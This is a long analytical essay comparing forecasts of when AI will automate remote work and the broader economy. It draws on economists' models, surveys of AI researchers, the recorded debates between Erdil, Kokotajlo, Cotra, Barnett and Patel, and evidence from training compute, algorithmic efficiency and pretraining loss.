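In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson judges AI's progress by its share of the world's income. Far more of that income goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI. AI's share has long been tiny and has risen very slowly. Hanson thinks displacement will be worth worrying about once that share is high, and he was fairly sure that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years.

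He also distrusts impressive demonstrations. Some persuaded him to leave physics for AI in 1983, and he later concluded that similar ones have appeared every decade since 1950.

Hanson expects fast growth once human-level AI arrives. A typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, but the economy cannot double that fast because people take decades to multiply. If factories could make AI workers as well, the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect very fast growth after broad automation, so they disagree with Hanson mainly about when that growth will start.

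Erdil told Patel that extrapolating the automated share of the economy implies full automation is "centuries" away, and that he and Besiroglu reject this method. Earlier machines replaced people in particular tasks, and the displaced workers moved to tasks that machines could not do, so labor's share of income stayed high despite a great deal of automation. A technology that substitutes for labor in general would eventually leave no such tasks, so it cannot be predicted from past rates of automation.

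This is a good reason not to rule out 2045, but it gives no reason to expect full automation by then. Erdil and Besiroglu need other evidence for that, such as their count of missing capabilities.

Extrapolating AI revenue also gives very different dates depending on whether growth is assumed to be linear or exponential. If the leading AI companies' revenue, about $20 billion a year in December 2025, kept rising by $15 billion a year, as it had over the previous year, it would match total global wages in about 3,300 years. If it kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach that level in less than six years. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that revenue growth is now perhaps the most direct evidence that AI will become a large part of the economy within a decade.

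Hanson's measure may be more useful for checking Erdil's forecast than for making another one. If AI takes over tasks one after another, its share of income should rise well before it can do all remote work. Like Erdil's revenue threshold, this test is imperfect because cheap AI could do a lot of work for little revenue.

Hanson and Keller Scholl also looked for early signs of faster automation in US jobs. Their study, which Hanson summarized in *Automation*, used 1,505 expert reports on 832 types of job from 1999 to 2019. They found no significant change in the average level of automation. The strongest predictor of a job's automation was whether equipment set the pace of the work, which suggests traditional machinery rather than AI. Hanson acknowledged that the experts' standards might have drifted, which could hide a large increase. The data also end before employers could adopt chatbots.

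### Estimating the distance to human-level AI

Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, used another method, which concerns capability rather than adoption. He guessed that AI research in his own area had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and continues at the same pace, the remaining time is:

years left = T × (1 − f) / f

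If 20 years of progress covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years at the same rate. Hanson then asked other experts about their own fields. Their answers ranged from less than 1% for robotic grasping to 20% for language processing, while software had already passed human ability in constraint satisfaction.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, compared these answers with those from its larger 2016 survey. The table shows the median waits from the group's *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI).

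| Who answered | Responses | Median wait from 2020 | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |

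Hanson trusts experienced researchers more because they have seen a wider range of problems and know which simplifications make a demonstration work. But if a field has sped up, a longer career also includes more years of slow progress, which lowers the average pace over that career. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought their field was accelerating.

The assumption of a constant pace failed badly in language processing. Claire Cardie's 20% estimate in 2013 implied another 80 years before human-level performance. Within about a decade, language models could do most of what the field had been trying to do. For remote work, this example matters more than the slow progress in robotic grasping.

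Hanson has a separate argument against expecting human-level AI unusually early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argued that progress usually comes from many small steps. Locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. If AI develops in the same way and is at most halfway to human level after several decades, it is very unlikely to cover the rest in five years. An early arrival would be more likely if human-level AI depended on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, since even an average wait of two centuries would mean a chance of about 0.5% every year.

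This is a direct objection to the high near-term probabilities that broad priors give, but it depends on having at least a rough idea of how much progress remains. Hanson thinks experienced researchers have such an idea, while forecasters use broad priors because they doubt that anyone does.

### Forecasts based on economic output

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was nearing a "singularity", in which cheap computing replaces other inputs and growth keeps accelerating. His tests included whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether capital was receiving a larger share of income. Most of the tests found no such sign. A few trends did point toward a singularity, but at their existing pace they would take about a century to reach it.

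Nordhaus's tests depend on economic statistics, which Erdil expects to change little until automation is already broad. He would therefore expect most of the tests to be negative in the 2020s, even if remote work became fully automatable in 2045. Negative results are better evidence against automation within a few years than against Erdil's date.

Daron Acemoglu, another economist, estimated AI's effect over ten years in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The calculation multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use it for 23% of these within the decade. With an average saving of about 14%, the gain in productivity is:

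0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7% over ten years

Output would rise somewhat more because firms would also invest more, but Potlogea and Ho put Acemoglu's forecast gain at less than 2% of US GDP over the decade.

The calculation is reasonable for a fixed set of AI abilities, but it leaves out the tasks AI will learn to do later, which Erdil thinks matter most. Potlogea and Ho add that society can build AI workers much faster than it can raise people, and that in many standard economic models this growth in the workforce drives explosive economic growth. These replies show why Acemoglu's ten-year forecast cannot be extended to 2045 at the same annual rate. They do not show that the forecast itself is too low, because AI might not gain the necessary abilities within ten years.

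Economists can also accept rapid AI progress and still expect most people to keep working. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) collected forecasts for several rates of progress. According to *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* (Wilkins, 2026), the forecasts came from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

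Economists forecast that if AI progressed rapidly, annual US growth would rise to around 4% and labor force participation would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, equivalent to roughly 10 million jobs. The economists were far from certain. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050.

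Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. A low growth forecast is therefore weak evidence that an economist expects AI to remain limited.

### The argument from slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the use of those products across the economy as separate processes. New methods can appear quickly, but organizations still have to change their procedures, train staff and satisfy regulators, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite electricity as one precedent, because factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and production lines,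 which took decades.

Besiroglu accepts part of this argument. He told Patel that calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion" would leave out the changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities that happened at the same time. He expects that similar changes will have to accompany AI, but still thinks the result will be much faster growth.

Erdil's date does not depend directly on adoption, but slow adoption could delay it by reducing the revenue available for chips and research. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some abilities require experience in real workplaces, where developers cannot always experiment quickly or safely. If so, slow adoption would hold back capability too. Erdil also considers real-world data a bottleneck, so this argument challenges his date more seriously than the history of electric motors does.

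Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects AI to spread faster than earlier technologies did. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. In *Scott Alexander's AI Opinions*, he gives a median of about 10 years for AI, partly because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage. AI could also help firms adopt it. In *My AI Opinions*, he adds that success in jobs that need no government approval could persuade regulators to allow AI in others.

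Alexander's median estimate is four years between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that is clearly better than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. With a gap that short, much more capable AI would usually arrive before firms had finished adopting the earlier systems, so past adoption rates would be a poor guide. However, the four-year gap is only a forecast.

### What AI researchers expect

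The largest survey of AI researchers produced two very different forecasts for full automation. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 1,714 answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

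"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey that asked some AI researchers when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast from 774 answers was a 50% chance by 2116 and a 10% chance by 2037.

| Survey year | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
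|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Expected delays in adoption should not explain the difference, since both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

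Grace and colleagues did not know the cause, but the questions differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. This may have made them think of obstacles they would otherwise have missed. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

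Another change in wording had a large effect. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level performance on every task, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years, until 2040. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years, until 2057.

Hanson regards such inconsistencies as a reason to distrust researchers' shorter estimates, but they are an equally good reason to distrust the longer ones. The question about tasks covers physical work as well as remote work, so its median of 2047 suggests that researchers are slightly more optimistic about AI than Erdil. The median of 2116 for occupations suggests that they are far less optimistic than he is. The survey therefore doesn't show whether researchers as a group consider 2045 early or late.

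AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024. Its results were still to come when AI Impacts' *FAQ* appeared in October 2025.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

A newer survey more clearly supports the view that 2045 is early. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence. The survey defined this as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

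The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century. Including it gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and moves the overall median to the late 2050s. The chance by 2039 falls to about 20%, compared with Erdil's 30% by 2035. The experts were more cautious than Erdil even though their definition allowed AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. Part of the difference could come from the time it takes for most of the panel to agree.

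Question wording may also affect these forecasts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticizes the wording of an earlier question to the panel. It also cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which asking for odds instead of a percentage changed the estimated risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. That question concerned a much rarer event, so the effect on forecasts of AI timelines is probably far smaller.

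The panel's short-term forecasts are also a reason for some caution about its long-term ones. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

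## What the 2023 and 2025 debates showed the forecasters disagree about

Surveys show how far apart forecasts are but seldom show why. Four conversations between November 2023 and April 2025 are more informative, because in each one Erdil had to defend his dates against questions or rival forecasts.

### The November 2023 dialogue

*AI Timelines* is the record of a three-hour written discussion between Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Cotra (then at Open Philanthropy) and Erdil, hosted by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. The three forecasters each gave a median for how many years it would take until AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

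Kokotajlo and Cotra used much the same forecasting model but disagreed about its inputs. Kokotajlo's compute requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower, partly because he thought developers could train AI mostly on short tasks. An AI model trained on 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment might need only 100 million examples of tasks lasting a million seconds, or about 12 days. Cotra expected that developers would need larger models and more tinkering, because the models of 2023 were poor at learning new things from a few examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs.

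At the time, companies could still enlarge their training runs just by spending more. Cotra expected runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which further growth would depend on building more chip factories. She gave a 25% chance of automation by then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Moving from 25% to 50% requires only evidence that is three times as likely if automation is close as if it isn't, so a modest difference in judgment accounts for much of the nine years between their medians.

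Erdil's disagreement with Cotra came instead from his uncertainty about Davidson's takeoff model. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think the model had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

For illustration, suppose Cotra's view implies an 80% chance of automation within 40 years, and Erdil gives a 20% chance if the model fails. With equal weight on the two cases, his overall chance is 50% (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), so his median is 40 years. That median falls between two very different futures, and he had no particular reason to expect automation in the 2060s.

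He thought it most likely that training runs would reach 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP in five to ten years, before shortages of chips and other supplies slowed their growth. AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within five years, and a leading AI company might earn $30 billion a year after ten. AI would be valuable in the way the technology industry already was, but it would still have bizarre weaknesses, like GPT-4's inability to play tic-tac-toe well. Engineers would gradually remove these weaknesses until AI surpassed people at everything.

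Kokotajlo asked why this last stage should take 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that his median of around 2065 reflected the betting odds he would accept on intuition. He gave a one-in-three chance that automation would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175.

Kokotajlo then sketched a fast scenario and asked the others how each stage would change their probability of AGI by 2027. He later stressed that the scenario was a thought experiment and slightly faster than his median forecast.

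| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: developers train it as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
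| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Cotra's probability rises steadily because she found the whole story plausible and mainly doubted its speed. Erdil's jumps by 65 points at the last stage because, he explained, an AI able to do basically all the work of an AI company would already be AGI. If it could do only the company's research, he might not raise his probability at all.

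### Why Erdil's median fell

By March 2025, when Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts on Epoch's podcast, Erdil's median forecast had moved from 40 years away to 30. He had been too pessimistic about mathematics, and now thought AI would probably win an Olympiad gold medal in about half the time he had expected. He considered it a more important mistake to have expected revenue growth to slow as AI companies got larger. OpenAI's revenue had roughly tripled in 2024, and he expected it to triple again in 2025, to about $12 billion. He no longer found OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 implausible.

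In comments on *AI Timelines* early that year, he said he had not shortened his timeline further because AI had improved at staying coherent over long tasks and carrying out plans only about as fast as he had expected. Cotra's timelines had also become substantially shorter, because AI agents were improving almost twice as fast as she had expected on programming tasks that take people a few hours. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027.

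Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way". If new evidence always moves a forecast earlier, the forecaster could anticipate the next revision and make it now. Erdil replied that he had not revised his forecast often enough to suspect a bias, although he recalled that before he studied AI he might have put 30% annual growth 200 years away. Within weeks, he again moved his forecast earlier. A handful of revisions can't establish a bias, but the pattern gives more reason to suspect one.

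Also in March, Gus Docker interviewed Erdil alone for the Future of Life Institute about GATE. Erdil said the large economic effects might come ten years or more after a slowdown around 2030. That answer is consistent with a median of either 2045 or 2055.

The 2045 date he gave Patel in April was about 18 years earlier than his date in the 2023 dialogue. His remarks about revenue and mathematics explain the first eight years of that shift, but he gave no reason for the other ten. He may have changed his method, which could move the date by a decade without any new evidence about AI. In March he reasoned from missing capabilities and evolution, but in his April essay he reasoned from revenue and human brains.

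### Small fixes or new capabilities

Patel, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander about *AI 2027*, put the case for short timelines to Erdil and Besiroglu. He drew on the idea of "unhobbling" from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. On this view, the models of 2025 are already a basic form of general intelligence, but the way people train and use them holds them back. Developers train them largely on text, with little experience of office software such as Slack or Gmail. Users give them a few minutes' worth of context about a job that a person would take months to learn. Until shortly before the debate, models also had to answer without time to think. Removing such constraints should be easier than creating new kinds of intelligence.

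Besiroglu replied that someone could have said the same five years earlier about AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. It too might have looked like a small general intelligence that only needed some text and context. He argued that adding these would not have worked, and that developers had to rethink how they trained models.

Patel thought the situation had changed. A researcher trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 had nothing to start from, whereas developers in 2025 had language models with broad knowledge and several proven ways of improving them. He suggested that language models might have been the big missing piece, and that the rest could be added on top. Erdil asked why anyone should believe this. AlphaZero had also impressed people, but its methods worked poorly when researchers tried them on mathematics and other subjects.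 The methods that produced reasoning might similarly fail to produce agency, the ability to pursue a goal independently over many steps.

Patel suggested that work on a computer is made up of simple tasks like booking a flight. Erdil answered that everything people do is made up of body movements, and the difficulty lies in combining them. He gave the example of Claude, Anthropic's model, playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had read so much about the game that it could probably have told a human player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but it got stuck there for 48 hours. Patel took this to mean that developers only had to connect the model's knowledge to its actions, and Erdil questioned whether that was easy.

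Patel also pointed out that a language model might earn $100 billion, whereas AlphaZero never would. He said that such revenue would be good evidence that the model was accomplishing people's goals. Erdil replied that people pay trillions of dollars for oil. High revenue shows that a product is useful, but not that it is a few fixes away from doing every job.

The AlphaZero comparison is a good reason not to infer general ability from one impressive skill, but it is less convincing as a guide to what language models lack. AlphaZero could only play board games, so training it on text would have meant building a different system. Claude already had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it, which fits Patel's description of a hobbled model at least as well as it fits Erdil's view.

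Erdil had come close to Patel's position a month earlier. He told Barnett it was more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of data showing models making and carrying out plans could easily give models the agency they lacked. Nobody had such data, and he did not know how expensive it would be to generate. Barnett suggested recording people at work, training a model on the recordings until it sometimes succeeded, and then using reinforcement learning to build on its successes. Erdil thought this was probably the most promising route, and Mechanize's training environments serve a similar purpose.

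Whether to call agency "unhobbling" or "a new capability" is therefore partly a question of wording. Both sides could agree that agency requires a large amount of new training data and still disagree by decades about how long the data will take to produce, and about how many similar gaps will remain afterwards.

### The points of real disagreement

The forecasters disagree mainly about how many abilities AI models still lack. Erdil and Barnett discussed a puzzle in which one of several numbered files contains a password and the rest are empty. Opening a file costs a dollar, and the player knows that if a file is empty, all the files with lower numbers are empty too. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Reasoning models opened files at random. Barnett expected developers to fix this kind of failure within a few years, because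 models kept solving benchmarks soon after people proposed them. Erdil expected it to take longer, because models that solved one set of puzzles kept failing at others that were no harder for people.

They also disagree about whether AI can automate research before it has general intelligence. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra compared a future AI engineer to a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon. The AI would be excellent at coding because developers had trained it to code, even if it learned unfamiliar skills much more slowly than a person. Cotra thought the gaps in its skills would cause delays, whereas Kokotajlo expected companies to work around them quickly. Erdil told Patel that tests of AI research consist of compact problems with clear measures of success. A person who did well on them would probably be a good researcher, because in people these skills go together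 with many others, but an AI that does well often lacks those other skills.

Patel and Erdil also disagreed about how Moravec's paradox applies to long-term planning. The paradox implies that AI will master recently evolved skills first. Patel argued that planning evolved recently, since no animal could do remote work, so AI should master it soon. Erdil thought animals already had many of the abilities a worker needs, including the pursuit of long-term goals. In his view, people pulled ahead largely because language and culture gave them much better information to learn from. If so, planning is an old skill and may be hard for AI. Neither offered a way to test their claims.

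Forecasters also disagree about which uses of AI would transform the economy. Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would rapidly advance science. Erdil objected that extra geniuses soon add little. The Duke of Wellington reportedly said that Napoleon's presence was worth 40,000 soldiers, but ten Napoleons in one army would not be worth 400,000. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Erdil added that most of the world's income goes to labor, while formal research explains only part of productivity growth, which is only part of economic growth. He therefore expected most of the gain to come from AI doing enormous amounts of ordinary work. He also doubted that more AI researchers would help much without more compute for experiments.

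Barnett and Erdil both rejected the story in which AI geniuses automate research first, but Barnett expected 5% annual growth in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it in 35 years. Rejecting that story is therefore compatible with fairly short timelines.

The forecasters also disagree about whether widely useful products should appear well before transformative AI. Cotra had expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants before AI could do hour-long programming tasks, but in early 2025 she still had no such assistant that she wanted to use. She took this as some evidence for longer timelines. Kokotajlo thought it was hardly any evidence for them, because he expected very useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. At the other extreme, Erdil emphasizes revenue and expects economic effects to build up over many years.

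Finally, they differ in how far they trust a model that gives a startling answer. Erdil and Cotra invoked Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even when one allows for the law. Erdil thought the correction should multiply the forecast time, while Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend. For example, people don't halve the slope of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, to allow for surprises. This distinction is sound for the growth of compute but less helpful for the compute requirement, which has no measured trend and was the input on which Kokotajlo and Cotra differed most.

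### Differences over the event

Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question in 2023, so the tenfold gap between their forecasts was a real disagreement. Many other comparisons are between forecasts of different events. Barnett suspected that many people with timelines of two or three years were thinking of a particular capability, such as excellent scientific reasoning, rather than the broad automation that he and Erdil were discussing.

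Erdil's timelines are short for less extreme events. He told Barnett that within ten years, and quite plausibly by 2030, AI would probably match the economic impact that the internet had had by 2020. His median estimate was that US output in 2030 would be about 5% lower without AI. He pointed out that this effect was more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate, even though Acemoglu's covered a full decade.

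The forecasters also made different assumptions about politics. In 2023 Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would not delay AI by more than a year. Cotra's distribution included slower outcomes caused by regulation and by companies' worries about bad publicity. Erdil thought such factors could matter but made no specific allowance for them, treating them as part of a larger set of obstacles he might have missed.

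## Whether a wide range of compute requirements still fits the evidence from frontier models

Forecasters cannot directly measure how much compute full labor automation would require, but they can observe what AI can and cannot do at each scale of training. A broad prior should change as these observations accumulate.

### What a failure does to the prior

Take a log-uniform prior from 1e26 to 1e41 eFLOP, and suppose training runs reach 10^c without producing full automation. The forecaster rules out every requirement up to 10^c and spreads the lost probability evenly over the rest of the range:

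P(R ≤ 10^x) = (x − c) / (41 − c)

The median requirement is now halfway between c and 41, so it rises by half an order of magnitude (OOM) for every OOM that compute passes. The chance that the next OOM will be enough, 1/(41 − c), also rises.

| Largest run without full automation | OOMs left | Median requirement | Chance that the next OOM is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | 15 | 1e33.5 | 6.7% |
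| 1e27 | 14 | 1e34 | 7.1% |
| 1e28 | 13 | 1e34.5 | 7.7% |
| 1e31 | 10 | 1e36 | 10% |
| 1e36 | 5 | 1e38.5 | 20% |

The median date also gets later, but by less than the time that passes. At a steady 1.1 OOMs a year, compute grows by one OOM in about 11 months, while the distance to the median requirement shrinks by only half an OOM. A forecaster whose only new evidence was that full automation had not yet happened would therefore move the median date about six months later every year.

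Between November 2023 and April 2025, Erdil's forecast became 18 years earlier, although failure alone would have made it about eight months later. He attributed the first part of that change to faster progress in mathematics and higher revenue. Both are partial successes, which the formula above ignores.

### How much compute recent models used

To apply the formula, a forecaster has to know how much training compute has grown, which became harder to judge after 2024. Until then, each new GPT model had used more training compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text) and applied it to a smaller model.

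Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 1e26 FLOP. Google had trained Gemini Ultra with about 5e25 FLOP three years earlier. If training runs had kept growing fourfold a year from there, they would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by 2026.

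According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 1e26. The disclosure is therefore firm evidence about ordinary frontier models but not about the largest run, which the forecasting formula requires.

Estimates of training compute also depend on what they include. Pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also spend compute on generating synthetic data, on models that grade other models, and on training small models to imitate large ones. The usual count for a training run leaves out much of this compute.

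Learning that a model used less compute than outsiders had assumed does not by itself lower its effective compute. Its abilities are unchanged, so its developer must have used better algorithms or data than the outsiders assumed. Kaplan's explanation is similar: according to the account of the essay in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability gains in recent years. Kaplan even thought that a developer working at full speed might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 1e26 FLOP.

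Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from data on 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, they attributed 80% to 90% of the differences in performance to training compute. The two findings cover different periods, and Kaplan's is about a single company with access to its own records. The difference between them may reflect a real change, since 2025 is also when OpenAI stopped relying on larger runs. But Anthropic has not published the data needed to repeat the comparison for 2026.

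### Algorithmic efficiency and GATE's ceiling

The answer now depends mostly on the efficiency factor. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and benchmarks on a single scale, so they could compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, twice Epoch's earlier figure for language models and far above the 70% a year in GATE.

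The table applies several rates to a run of 1e26 FLOP at the end of 2026, with the start of 2025 as the base. The last column shows how long each rate, if constant, would take to reach GATE's ceiling, a total gain of 4 OOMs.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | In OOMs a year | Effective compute of the run | Years from 2025 to a gain of 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (GATE) | 0.23 | 3e26 | 17 |
| 3-fold (Epoch's earlier estimate) | 0.48 | 9e26 | 8 |
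| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 0.78 | 4e27 | 5 |
| 10-fold (industry rumor) | 1.0 | 1e28 | 4 |

The effective compute of the same physical run could therefore fall anywhere within a range of 1.5 OOMs. Even at the highest value, 13 of the prior's original 15 OOMs remain, so the uncertainty about inputs is still small compared with the uncertainty about the requirement.

Ho and colleagues' rate does give some reason to think GATE's ceiling is too low. At sixfold a year, developers would already have used about 1.6 of the 4 OOMs and would reach the limit in early 2030. In GATE, progress also slows well before that point, because Epoch AI made the growth rate proportional to the OOMs remaining. With 1.6 OOMs gone, this factor alone cuts the growth rate to 60% of what the same research effort would otherwise yield. Neither Kaplan's remarks nor OpenAI's published record suggests a slowdown, though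 rising research spending could be hiding one.

This doesn't refute the 70% figure, because Epoch meant it for progress toward automating every task, while Ho and colleagues measured progress on benchmarks. If efficiency for the hardest tasks is growing at only 70% a year, a run of 1e26 FLOP counts as 3e26 eFLOP for those tasks and 4e27 eFLOP for the rest, so a single measure of effective compute no longer describes both.

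### What pretraining loss adds

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning. It tracks progress without counting compute, and it captures larger runs, better data and better algorithms together, since all of them improve prediction. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a shared measure of progress for the industry.

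*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. On its face, this is evidence against forecasts that progress will slow toward 2030.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation for the break, which is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale pretraining for two years. An OpenAI executive had described the model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the average over the whole period is more informative than either line. Loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or 0.057 a year, which is two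 and a half times the old rate rather than seven times.

Anthropic's figures support this explanation. Their slope changed much less than OpenAI's, although 机器之心, which lists the values, describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026. Loss fell by 0.020 a year, from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It then fell somewhat faster, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the internal model of November. The rate from April to November was about 0.04 a year, twice the earlier rate. A sudden industry-wide improvement in pretraining should have shown up more clearly at Anthropic. The two companies use different test data, so only the changes in slope are comparable.

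Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artifact, and notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The test set is also small. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the shape.

Converting loss into effective compute requires knowing how much of the loss is removable by training. Under the scaling law behind the Direct Approach, removable loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.902 for o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is equivalent to 0.5 OOMs of compute if all of the loss is removable, 1.1 if half of o3's loss is permanent, and 1.7 if 65% of it is. DeepMind fitted the exponents to different models and text, so these values are only a rough check. They are compatible with most of the efficiency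 rates in the table above.

Loss also doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which have been some of the largest in recent models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that the capabilities of open-weight reasoning models at a fixed pretraining loss still rose 52% as fast as capabilities at the open-weight frontier.

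The reverse has also happened. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate of a four- to tenfold acceleration in the improvement of OpenAI's loss, without an equivalent acceleration in capability indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a later hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model can get better at predicting the next word without gaining as much from reasoning at length.

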